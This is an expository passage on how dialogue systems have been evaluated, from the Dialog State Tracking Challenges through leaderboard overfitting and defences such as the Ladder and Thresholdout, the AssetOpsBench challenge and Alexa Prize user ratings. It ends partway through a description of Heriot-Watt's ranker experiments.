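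Dialogue state tracking means estimating the user's goal from the whole conversation so far. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a restaurant system that asks which part of town the user wants. The user says, "The north uh area." The system's speech and language components give a probability of 0.2 to North African food and 0.1 to the north of town. The system asks again, the user requests a cheap place in the north, and this time the correct reading gets 0.8. After hearing about one restaurant, the user asks for something similar in the south. The tracker must change the area but keep the price, although the user has not repeated "cheap".

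A conventional system acts on the recogniser's top guess. A statistical tracker instead keeps a probability, known as a belief, for each goal the user might have, and updates it after every turn. SYS4 appears to have been AT&T's entry, since both its 742 calls and its first place match the system in Williams (2011), *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*. That system used the rule

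b′(s) = k · Σ P_asr(u) · P_act(u | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief in goal s, and b′(s) is the new one. The sum runs over the recogniser's guesses u about what the user said. P_asr(u) is the recogniser's confidence in a guess, and P_act(u | s, a) is the probability that a user with goal s would say u after the system's action a. The constant k makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a caller asks twice for route 61C. The first time, the recogniser gives 0.5 to 61A, 0.4 to 61C and 0.05 to 51C. The second time, it gives 0.5 to 51C, 0.4 to 61C and 0.05 to 61A. The top guess is wrong both times. If all three routes were equally likely at the start and callers always name the route they want, the tracker can multiply each route's two scores, which gives 0.16 for 61C and 0.025 for each of the others. After rescaling these products to sum to 1, the tracker's belief in 61C is about 0.76.

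Results on the real calls were more mixed. AT&T's tracker picked the correct route in 52.6% of answers, against 50.6% for the recogniser's top guess, and the correct date in 80.3%, against 71.7%. But it was less accurate than the top guess on locations (55.7% against 59.3%) and times (40.1% against 51.0%). The figures for dates and times come from fewer than 200 answers each.

Software bugs caused some of the losses. Others occurred because the developers had set the starting belief in each location by counting its bus stops. The airport had only one stop, so the system gave it a very low starting belief even though many callers wanted to go there. AT&T tried to correct such faults in a second public deployment in the winter of 2011–12, which received 1,037 calls. Tracking then slightly improved accuracy for routes, origins and destinations but lowered it for days and times, as Williams (2012)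 reports in *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems*.

One remaining problem was that recognisers repeat their mistakes. The update rule treats two identical mishearings as independent evidence, so it assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. Williams attributed this to generative models, which combine separate estimates of how users behave and how recognisers err. Discriminative models looked more promising because they learn directly from labelled examples which goal is correct, and can learn to discount a repeated error.

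### Why the organisers turned to recordings

By 2012 researchers had several kinds of tracker but had not compared them carefully. Laboratories had tested their methods on different tasks, with different speech recognisers and different measures. That year, in the position paper *A belief tracking challenge task for spoken dialog systems*, Williams proposed releasing labelled calls from the Spoken Dialog Challenge with a scoring program. Teams would enter only a tracker, and the organisers would score it on a held-out test set.

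Cost was a large part of the argument, because many research groups could not build a complete spoken dialogue system without dedicated funding. Entrants to the live challenge also had to keep up with timetable changes that sometimes arrived only days in advance, and to answer calls forwarded from Pittsburgh, in one case to Europe. Only three teams fielded systems over the challenge's two live rounds.

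A fixed corpus also gave every tracker the same input. In the live test, callers, telephone lines and speech recognisers all differed between systems, so nobody could tell how much of SYS4's lead came from its tracker. In DSTC, teams first received labelled dialogues with baseline and scoring programs. Several months later the organisers released unlabelled test dialogues, and teams had a week to return their trackers' output.

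This was static evaluation, with the same drawback as the ATIS tests of recorded travel queries. In a running system, the tracker affects the conversation it has to track. If it correctly identifies the north of town after the user's first reply, the system need not ask again, but in the recording the user makes the second remark anyway. Recordings also don't show how a tracker that confuses users would handle their confusion.

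The organisers tried to reproduce some of this mismatch by taking the test dialogues from systems whose dialogue manager, the component that decides what to say, did not appear in the training data. A tracker that had learned patterns specific to the training systems would then lose accuracy, much as it might when installed in a new system. This is a sensible check on overfitting but only a partial substitute for live use, because the change in the conversations came from a system somebody else had built and was the same for every entrant.

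The format also narrowed what a team could improve. AT&T's closely directed questions may have helped it win the live test, but DSTC entrants could not change the questions the system asked.

### DSTC1 and the problem of generalisation

The first Dialog State Tracking Challenge, in 2013, used 15,000 dialogues between Pittsburgh bus passengers and various dialogue systems. Nine research groups submitted 27 entries. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Williams, Raux and colleagues, 2013) reports that fewer than half the entries beat simple baselines on two of the four test sets, and identifies generalisation as a key problem.

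Tracking helped most in dialogue systems whose speech recognition confidence scores were poor at separating right guesses from wrong ones. A team's apparent success could therefore depend on which system had produced the calls.

Henderson, Thomson and Williams (2014) report in *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge* that trackers in the first two rounds often beat the baseline by more on development data than on test data. Teams may have over-tuned their trackers, but the organisers' deliberate change of dialogue system could also explain the difference.

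### From a thousand measurements to nine

A tracker can be good in several ways, and in 2013 researchers had not agreed on how to measure one. The organisers collected 11 metrics from their advisers and the participants, and applied them to different parts of the user's goal and at different points in the dialogue. This produced more than 1,000 measurements per entry, so teams had no clear target and almost any entry could look good on some measure.

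Many of the metrics turned out to be redundant. The 11 fell into four clusters, whose members tended to rank trackers alike. For DSTC2 and DSTC3, the organisers chose three featured metrics that were largely uncorrelated with one another:

- Accuracy is the fraction of turns on which the tracker's top hypothesis is correct.
- L2, also known as the Brier score, measures the quality of the probabilities. It adds up the squared differences between the tracker's probabilities and the right answer, which has probability 1, so lower is better.
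- The third metric, from an analysis called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), measures how well a tracker's confidence separates its correct outputs from its errors. It gives the rate of correct acceptances at a threshold that allows a false-acceptance rate of 5%.

L2 distinguishes between trackers with equal accuracy. Suppose two trackers rank the right restaurant area first. One gives it a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong area 0.1, for a score of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The other gives it 0.4 and two wrong areas 0.3 each, for a score of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. A dialogue system could safely act on the first result but should probably ask a question after the second. The ROC metric is harder to use in a ranking because it allows a fair comparison only between trackers of similar accuracy.

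The organisers applied the three metrics to the user's combined constraints, to the details the user had requested, such as a phone number, and to the way the user was searching. This gave nine featured numbers, though the full results for DSTC3 still contained 1,265 per tracker. Williams and colleagues wrote in their 2014 summary that featuring a few metrics focused teams' efforts, so the choice was a deliberate attempt to steer engineering. Including L2 gave teams a reason to produce well-calibrated probabilities as well as correct first guesses.

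### Changing goals and unfamiliar words

DSTC2 moved from bus information to restaurant search and from real passengers to crowdworkers, whom the organisers asked to find places that matched given constraints. Bus passengers had almost always kept the same goal throughout a call, but DSTC2 users changed theirs in about 40% of dialogues, often because the system reported that nothing matched. Trackers therefore had to detect when a goal had changed and discard the earlier one, even if there had been good evidence for it.

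The best trackers reached about 78% accuracy, against 72% for the baseline. Trackers that relied on the organisers' language-understanding output could reach at most about 85%, because that output contained errors. The best entries had therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling. Smith (2014), in *Comparative Error Analysis of Dialog State Tracking*, found that different methods made different kinds of error, so no approach was best in every respect.

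DSTC3 tested whether trackers could cope with subjects missing from their training data. Teams trained their trackers on 3,235 restaurant dialogues, and the organisers tested them on 2,275 dialogues that also covered pubs and coffee shops. Users in the test dialogues could also ask for places that were near a landmark, had a television or internet access, or allowed children. Teams saw only 11 labelled dialogues from the wider domain in advance, for debugging. Users changed their goals in 16.5% of the test dialogues, compared with 41.1% of the training dialogues.

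Seven teams submitted 28 trackers, and only around half beat the best baseline at identifying the user's full set of constraints. That baseline used hand-written rules based on a tracker that Zhuoran Wang and Oliver Lemon had developed for DSTC1. Its rules did not depend on the subject of the conversation, so it was hard to beat when the subject changed.

Relative to the baseline, some teams did worse on the kinds of information they had seen in training than on new kinds. Henderson and colleagues suggest over-tuning as a possible cause. These teams may have fitted special models to the familiar kinds and used general models for the rest. This difference is better evidence of over-tuning than a drop between development and test scores, because the results for familiar and new kinds come from the same test calls. It is still indirect evidence, since the baseline may have been stronger on the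 familiar kinds.

### What spread among the teams

Before DSTC, most work on tracking used generative models. By 2014, discriminative models were dominant, and the most successful entries all used them. Some were conditional random fields, which label a sequence as a whole, and others were recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from turn to turn.

Teams also began to bypass the language-understanding component. *Word-Based Dialog State Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Henderson, Thomson and Young, 2014) describes a tracker that inferred the user's goal directly from the speech recogniser's output and performed consistently well on all the DSTC2 metrics. In DSTC3, the organisers compared entries with an imaginary tracker that always chose correctly from the language-understanding output. Four teams' best entries beat it on 3 to 7% of turns. These teams had also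 used the speech recogniser's output, which apparently let them recover information that the language-understanding component had lost. They made more errors on other turns, and none beat the imaginary tracker overall.

In their review of the series, the organisers Williams, Raux and Henderson (2016) credit it with supporting the move to discriminative models, the use of discriminative methods that handle sequences, and the direct use of speech recognition results.

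The contest format may have helped discriminative methods win. Teams received thousands of labelled turns and then had to predict the labels on more turns, which is what such models are trained to do. But the format alone does not explain the shift, because Williams had already recommended discriminative methods based on live calls, where repeated recognition errors had caused the generative tracker to make mistakes.

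### Whether better tracking improved whole dialogues

When Williams proposed the corpus, he expected critics to object that it could not measure how tracking affected a working system. He answered that earlier studies had already shown that good tracking improves dialogue, so it made sense to study tracking by itself. Laboratory experiments supported this, but the public deployments gave weaker support because tracking had lowered accuracy for some kinds of information.

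AT&T's system, SYS4, came first in the live challenge, but it combined belief tracking with closely directed questions and its own speech recogniser, so the result does not show how much the tracking helped. The study of its calls compared the tracker's output with the recogniser's top results, turn by turn, but did not measure how many callers would have got their bus times without the tracker.

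After three rounds of DSTC, Henderson and colleagues still wanted work to verify that gains on the challenge metrics led to better complete dialogue systems. The challenge results could not show this, because no submitted tracker had influenced a conversation. A direct test would run one dialogue system with two different trackers, assign live callers to them at random and compare task completion. This would bring back much of the expense that teams had avoided by using a fixed corpus.

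## What repeated submissions do to a hidden test set, 2015 onward

The first Dialog State Tracking Challenges gave each team a week to return its output on the test dialogues. Many other contests keep a scoring server open for weeks or months and report a score after every submission. Even if the organisers never release the answers, a team can learn about them by comparing its scores. In 2015 computer scientists worked out how much a team could gain this way and designed leaderboards that reveal less. A later study of real contests found that the gain was usually small, but most of those contests had far more test items than people can rate by hand in a dialogue contest.

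### Learning the answers from the scores

Suppose a hidden test has 4,000 yes/no questions. A team submits a list of answers, changes one and submits again. The accuracy rises by 1/4,000 if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if it is wrong. With enough submissions, the team could recover every answer.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much faster attack, which works without even looking at the questions:

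1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Record the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

On 4,000 questions, the accuracy of a random list has a standard deviation of √(0.25/4,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. The lists that the team keeps therefore average about 50.6%, and a majority vote combines their small advantages. The table gives the expected scores, using a normal approximation. On new questions, every expected score would be 50%.

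| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of the kept lists |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,600 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain from the vote grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. By the same approximation, the gain is about 0.23 × √(k/n) while it is small, so it doubles with four times as many submissions and halves with four times as many test items.

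Their simulation used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack steadily improved that score but not accuracy on the other 8,000. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as the contest site Kaggle did, gave no protection, because the attack works whenever reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for n = 4,000.

Few research teams would submit random answers, but a team that trains many variants of a system, keeps those that scored well and combines their outputs follows the same steps, starting with better answers. Some of its improvement may be false for the same reason.

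### Picking the best of several entries

A winning score can be too high even if nobody uses the feedback. Suppose k entries are equally good, with true quality μ, and the test measures each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard error s. The best observed score is then μ plus s times the largest of k standard normal variables. The probability that all k of them fall below z is Φ(z)^k, where Φ(z) is the probability that one does. Differentiating gives the density of the largest, and its mean is

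E(k) = ∫ z · k · Φ(z)^(k−1) · φ(z) dz

where φ is the normal density. This works out at 1.16 for k = 5, 1.54 for k = 10 and 2.0 for k = 27, the number of entries in the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge.

In the earlier example of 100 replies rated on a five-point scale, the standard error was about 0.10 points, so the top scorer among ten equally good systems would appear about 0.15 points better than it is. With 30 replies, it would appear about 0.28 points better, which could easily be mistaken for a real lead.

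The effect is smaller when the entries' errors are correlated, as they partly are when all entries answer the same questions. If the errors of any two entries have correlation ρ, the effect is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The effect is also smaller when the entries differ in quality, because the top score then partly reflects a better system.

The same arithmetic applies when a team chooses among its own variants, and when developers test private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and release only the best. This selection effect grows slowly with k and never exceeds s × √(2 ln k). The majority vote gains more because it combines information from many scores instead of picking the luckiest entry.

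### Leaderboards that reveal less

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, allowed one a month. Organisers also often round the scores. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) object that such limits make it harder for honest participants to improve their models.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, accepts any number of submissions but reports a new score only after a clear improvement. The organiser chooses a step size η, and the server then follows these rules, with lower error being better:

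1. Compute the new entry's error on the hidden set.
2. If it is lower than the team's best reported error by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
3. Otherwise, report the previous best again.

If the step is 0.01 and a team's best error so far is 0.30, an entry with an error of 0.295 gets back 0.30, and one with an error of 0.284 gets back 0.28. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however often it submits. Random variations mostly get back the same number, so the team learns little from them.

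Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test items, the best score the Ladder reports is, with high probability, within the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. The bound therefore depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, but it is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and 400 submissions, the expression is about 0.15 before any constant factor, which is more than the false gain from the original attack. In simulation, however, the Ladder showed only a small bias, even against a version of the attack adapted to it.

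A second version of the Ladder does not require a step size to be chosen. It compares the new entry with the previous best item by item, and requires the improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality through this version and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's. The replay shows that the Ladder need not distort a reliable ranking, but it does not show that the contest needed the Ladder, because little overfitting had occurred.

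The Ladder can still fail on a small test set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated a prediction task with 1,000 input variables, none of them related to the outcome, and a public score based on about 40 cases. Their attacker submitted a model for each variable, kept the variable that produced the last reported improvement, and repeated the search with the rest. After ten rounds, the model's public error was about 0.4, although its expected error on new data was about 1, no better than predicting the average. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so a modest limit would have stopped it. The researchers proposed reporting an average score over random resamples of the test data, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

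Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, the reusable holdout. It is meant for an analyst who has training data and wants to check results repeatedly against hidden data. For each check, their algorithm Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the quantity of interest, such as a model's accuracy, on both the training data and the hidden data.
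2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden value with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones with random labels, which no classifier can predict with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst selected 500 variables that correlated with the labels in both sets. With an ordinary hidden set, the resulting classifier appeared to be 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was correct to within the chosen tolerance.

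Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of uses Thresholdout permits grows roughly as the square of the hidden set's size, and recommends the Ladder as more accurate for leaderboards. Neither method suits a small set of human-rated replies. For 100 checks, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5% risk of failure, the main factor in the test-set size required by Thresholdout's guarantee is about 3,000 items, which must then be multiplied by a further constant.

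Kaggle's main protection is a second hidden set. Teams submit answers for all the test items without knowing which ones count towards the public score, and the remaining items decide the final ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends a strict version of this, in which the final evaluation uses only examples on which the server never reported accuracy.

A private set must also be large enough to rank the entries. *MS MARCO* (2021) examines a leaderboard for text search with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The public leader's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the metric, and was much less certain than its rank on the public queries. A private set can also become less useful as a hidden test if organisers keep reporting scores on it. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026),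 the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle later publishes the public and private scores for each submission, so researchers can measure how much teams overfitted. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores across 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If teams had mainly been fitting their models to the public test set, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled.

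Repeated submissions rarely led to overfitting on the public test set. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores rose together and stayed close to equal. The organisers of the other contest had not split the data at random. The largest of these contests received 35,247 submissions on a public set of 249,344 examples. A single team using that many submissions to attack that many yes/no items could have gained about 8 percentage points.

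The researchers also looked at the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. Two of the four largest contests showed gaps of about one percentage point, but in one of them the private scores were higher. A statistical test showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions and least among teams' first attempts. This suggests some overfitting, but too little to change the main results.

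Five accuracy contests had much larger gaps. One was the contest with the faulty split, and the other four had test sets that were small in some sense. One of these had only 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that 10,000 test examples is a reasonable minimum.

Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation for such results. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest entry scores well above its previous best is effectively applying the Ladder to itself.

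*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls these findings deeply surprising and cites similar evidence from the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, where the ranking of models stayed largely the same on new test images. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic about public leaderboards, and illustrates its view with the contests that had the largest gaps between public and private scores. Because these contests were picked for their gaps, they show that a public score can mislead, but not how often this happens.

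### When the Kaggle result applies to dialogue

The Kaggle finding should carry over best to dialogue tasks with fixed labels and thousands of test items, such as state tracking. But turns from one conversation resemble each other, much like recordings from one person, so the 2,275 test dialogues in the third Dialog State Tracking Challenge are a better measure of the test set's size than the number of turns. The finding also assumes a random split between public and private data, which the state tracking organisers deliberately avoided.

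Human-rated tests are usually much smaller. On 100 yes/no items, 50 random submissions would be enough to reach a public score of about 65% by majority vote. This attack doesn't work with random text on a reply-writing task, but a team can still choose the model or settings that happen to suit the 100 contexts. Organisers can prevent this by drawing new contexts for each round of ratings, but the selection effect remains, and noisier ratings make it larger.

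Roelofs and colleagues studied only classification contests on one platform. They left open whether teams overfit more in contests to predict numerical values, or on other platforms.

### Eleven questions for industrial agents

The CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge, held in late 2025, shows how hard it is to interpret results from a very small test. Teams improved AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which faults in a chiller its sensors can detect. One track covered the agents' planning and the other their execution of a given plan, and an LLM judge assessed the results. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse the submission logs in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*.

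Of the 149 teams that registered, 11 received a final rank. The logs contain 300 attempts over seven and a half weeks, of which 234 finished. Each team could make up to 50 attempts, and most ranked teams reached their best score within five finished submissions. The public score came from 11 development questions that the teams never saw, though they received feedback on six criteria for each. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 new questions.

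They had paired each new question with a development question on a similar task. A language model scored how similar in meaning the questions in each pair were, with identical sentences scoring 1. The scores averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.98.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries tested on both sets | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Mean hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
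| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

The data are too limited to establish Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance. With 13 entries, a correlation of −0.13 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. Each question was worth about 9 points. If the questions are a random sample, the score of a system that can answer half of all such questions has a standard error of about 15 points.

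Selection could explain much of the fall in planning scores, which looks like overfitting. Averaged over all development runs, agents completed 43% of the tasks. Across both tracks, the entries chosen for the hidden round averaged about 54% on the development questions and 47% on the new ones. Choosing the best public entries thus raised the average by about 11 points, but only about 4 of those points remained on the new questions. Teams also made more submissions in planning than in execution, which gave them more chances to keep a lucky score.

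One planning entry supports this explanation. Patel and colleagues could not examine its code but treated it as equivalent to the organisers' unmodified starter template, which would mean the team had not tuned it to the public questions. Its score still fell from 72.73 to 54.55, the same drop as two entries with much more elaborate methods.

The new questions also differed in difficulty, despite their similar wording. Agents completed a question about whether the system supported any forecasting models in 79% of development runs, but scored zero in all 35 runs on its partner, which asked what types of time series analysis the system supported. For another pair, about downloading sensor data, the completion rate went from 23% to 74%. Eleven questions are too few for such differences to cancel out reliably.

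The final formula gave the public score a weight of 0.6 and the hidden score 0.3, so the hidden round did not decide the winner by itself. The winning team scored 45.45 on the hidden questions in both tracks, while the fourth-place team scored 54.55 in planning and 63.64 in execution.

### What a fresh test set cannot fix

Overfitting to a test set is a different problem from optimising a bad metric. Let T be a system's score on one test, M its average score under the same metric on unlimited new data, and Q the quality that the organisers care about, expressed on the same scale. Then

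T − Q = (T − M) + (M − Q)

The first difference comes from the particular test items. Repeated submissions and selection can inflate it, and a fresh test set removes that inflation. The second difference comes from the metric, so adding new items doesn't change it. The Kaggle study measured only the first, because the public and private scores in each contest used the same metric.

AssetOpsBench had a fault in its final scoring formula that new test questions would not have revealed. The formula gave a nominal 10% weight to a measure of semantic match, but the organisers left that measure on a scale of 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed at most 0.05 points. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped the top two teams.

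If a dialogue metric gives bland replies high scores, a team can train its system to produce them, and the system will score just as well on new conversations, so its public and private scores may agree perfectly. The ATIS comparator would likewise have marked a helpful clarifying question wrong in any new set of recorded queries. To find such problems, organisers need a different kind of measurement, such as asking people to talk to the system.

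## The Alexa Prize: user ratings as a daily target, 2016–2023

The Alexa Prize had members of the public talk to the competing systems on a far larger scale than any earlier dialogue contest. Amazon announced the $2.5 million competition in September 2016. University teams built "socialbots", chatbots that hold casual spoken conversations through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Users rated the conversations from 1 to 5, and teams could follow their ratings daily while developing their systems. Amazon ran five editions of this contest, the SocialBot Grand Challenge, up to 2023.

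### From "let's chat" to the final

Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) describe the first edition in *Alexa Prize*. Amazon chose 18 teams, and 15 of them released a bot to the public in May 2017. When a user said "Alexa, let's chat", Amazon connected them to one of the bots at random without revealing which team had built it. Amazon's software turned the user's speech into text and the bot's replies into speech, and the teams built everything in between. The user could leave at any time, and Alexa then asked them to answer "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with one to five stars. Users could add spoken comments, which Amazon passed to the team with the rating.

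The goal was a bot that could hold a coherent, engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4. Amazon expected this to take many years.

The Alexa Prize assigned users to bots at random, so teams could not choose their users, whereas the sites in the 1992 ATIS trial had chosen theirs. A difference between two bots' average ratings was therefore unlikely to come from one bot having an easier audience.

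In 2017 the two bots with the highest average user ratings in the semifinals advanced to the final. Amazon chose a third finalist using scores from more than 1,000 employees who volunteered as judges, measurements of the conversations, and a review of the teams' technical papers. The public talked to the finalists for two more months before a closed event, where three invited people talked to the bots while five others listened and scored them.

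Amazon changed the format of the final in 2018, as Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) explain in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*. One person talked while three judges listened, and the conversation officially ended when a majority of the judges wanted it to stop. A team therefore had to please the public to reach the final and then a small panel to win.

### Which results can be compared

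Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won the 2017 final with an average score of 3.17 and an average conversation of 10 minutes 22 seconds. Just before the final, users had given the three finalists an average of 3.48. Judges tended to be stricter than the public, and Amazon's employee judges had rated the whole field 20% lower, so the lower score in the final doesn't mean that the bots had become worse. The conversation lengths are even less comparable. The finalists' median conversation with the public lasted only 1 minute 41 seconds, since ordinary users could leave whenever they liked, whereas the people in the final had come to talk.

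The table shows the figures from users. Those for the later editions come from *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, 2020), *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and Amazon's report on the fifth edition, *Advancing open domain dialog* (2023). The 90th-percentile length is the length that only a tenth of conversations exceeded.

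| Edition | User rating | What the rating covers | 90th-percentile length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.48 | Average of the three finalists before the final | 8:02, finalists over the whole contest |
| 2018 | 3.61 | Average reported for the contest | 9:58, finalists at the end of the semifinals |
| 2019–20 | 3.71 | Best bot's seven-day average | 14:19, highest for any bot |
| 2021 | 3.56 | Best bot's seven-day average | 12:07, highest for any bot |
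| 2023 | 3.50 | Best bot's seven-day average | 9:08 |

All of these figures fall short of the goal. Length appears to jump between 2018 and 2020 partly because the later figure is the highest for any bot. The finalists' average 90th-percentile length at the end of the semifinals, a consistent measure, was 9:58 in 2018, 12:19 in 2020 and 11:17 in 2021. In 2023 Amazon also let bots show pictures and other media. The best seven-day rating for those conversations was 3.54, with a 90th-percentile length of 14:27.

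Even the seven-day averages are hard to compare between years, because users may come to expect more. Amazon checked for this by sending a little traffic to the previous winner. In 2021 that bot's rating was 9.7% lower than a year earlier. The new finalists' average was 4.1% below the previous year's finalists' average, a smaller drop than the old winner's.

But the old bot's knowledge was also out of date, which could have lowered its rating. Annotators who scored individual replies on a five-point scale gave the 2021 finalists an average of 2.46, compared with 2.88 for the previous year's finalists. Amazon concluded that the bots had become worse, which is probably right, but the change in user ratings alone is not enough to show it.

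### What a star rating measured

Many users left no rating. *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20% of users rated their conversations with Athena, a finalist bot from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In Heriot-Watt University's data from 2017, fewer than half did. Users who stay to give a rating may have enjoyed the conversation more than those who leave without giving one, so the average rating may not represent all users.

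The ratings also varied widely. Venkatesh and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 across the 2017 bots, which is very large for a scale from 1 to 5. A team comparing two versions of its bot would therefore need about 1,800 ratings for each before a difference of 0.1 points equalled two standard errors. If one user in five leaves a rating, that means 9,000 conversations per version. Amazon could supply that many conversations, but a team that reacted to a day or two of ratings could easily have been responding to random variation.

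Outside raters often disagreed with users about the same conversation. Hu and colleagues asked people who had not taken part in the conversations to score 930 of them from 1 to 5. These raters gave an average of 2.84, compared with 3.37 from users, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.21. A third of the users gave five stars, but the outside raters gave five to just 3% of the conversations. The disagreement doesn't make the users wrong, since they knew whether they had enjoyed themselves, but it does mean that a team could not treat a star rating as an ordinary judgement of how good the dialogue was.

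Some ratings had little to do with the bot's conversation. In Athena's data, all 5,000 conversations that consisted only of a greeting got one star, and many of those users seem to have started the bot by accident. Ratings varied widely for conversations that ended after three or four exchanges, when Athena had barely finished asking for the user's name. Walker and colleagues took this as a sign of personal differences between users and left out conversations shorter than five exchanges when they modelled the ratings.

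Teams also had no control over speech recognition. They received text without the audio, so they could not measure how often Amazon's software misheard users. The Stanford AI Lab, whose bot Chirpy Cardinal came second in 2019–20, found that 22% of user utterances in an annotated sample were incomprehensible even to a human reader. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021), an account of the University of Southern California's bot, reports that an update to the recogniser in 2021 turned "stop" into "stapp", which frustrated people who were trying to leave.

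A user's mood might also affect the rating, but the direct evidence is weak. The Viola team found no correlation between ratings and automatic estimates of satisfaction and emotion from the user's voice, though these estimates were available for only 12 days. The evidence for an effect of personality is stronger. Hu and colleagues found that more agreeable users gave higher ratings, while extraversion made no difference.

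Average ratings also differed by topic. Late in the 2017 contest, conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60 and those about films and television 3.48, while the lowest-rated topic, the arts, averaged 2.14. A team could therefore raise its ratings by steering people towards subjects its bot handled well. The figures don't show by how much, because people who choose to discuss films may differ from those who choose the arts.

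A small trial from 2018 shows how the mix of users could hide an effect. Emory University's bot, Iris, suggested topics based on what it predicted each user would like. Returning users rated the bot 4.02 with this feature and 2.80 without it, while new users rated it 3.22 with the feature and 3.65 without it. Amazon cited the trial in support of personalisation, but the personalised version averaged slightly less across both groups, 3.33 against 3.46, because most of its ratings came from new users.

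### Conversation length as a substitute

Unlike ratings, conversation length is available for every user, and the contest's 20-minute goal made it a natural second target. A long conversation at least shows that the user chose not to leave, but the bot may have prolonged it by misunderstanding the user, and some people repeat themselves over and over.

Conversation length correlates strongly with user ratings across bots, but only very weakly within a single bot's conversations. Venkatesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the 2017 bots' median conversation lengths and their user ratings. Within a single bot's conversations, the correlation was 0.13 for about 32,000 conversations with Athena, and *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports 0.11 for Alana, Heriot-Watt's 2017 finalist.

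Averaging over thousands of people largely cancels out the difference between generous and harsh raters, so conversation length may help rank bots even though it is a weak indicator of how one person felt. The correlation of 0.81 comes from a small number of bots in a single year, and it might not hold if teams set out to lengthen conversations by any means.

The Athena researchers used a method that Walker and others had earlier applied to DARPA's Communicator calls. They tried to predict ratings and conversation length from features such as the topics discussed and how often the user paid a compliment. Their best model explained 13.5% of the variation in ratings but up to 97.5% of the variation in length. Features that other teams' bots could also supply still explained 86% of the variation in length. Walker and colleagues suggested that length might be the more reliable measure for training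 dialogue systems automatically.

The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because a measure can be easy to predict and still be a poor guide to quality. The features may also have revealed part of what the model was meant to predict. The researchers expressed them as fractions of the conversation to hide its length, but a single compliment in 41 exchanges gives 1/41, from which a flexible model can recover the 41.

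The Heriot-Watt team tested length as a training signal. Alana consisted of several smaller bots that each proposed a reply, and a program called a ranker chose between them. The researchers trained one version of a neural ranker on user ratings and another on conversation length:

1. For the first, they took replies from conversations rated 4 or 5 as good examples and replies from those rated 1 or 2 as bad ones.
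2. For the second, they took good examples from long conversations and bad ones from short conversations. They left out quiz games and the most extreme lengths.
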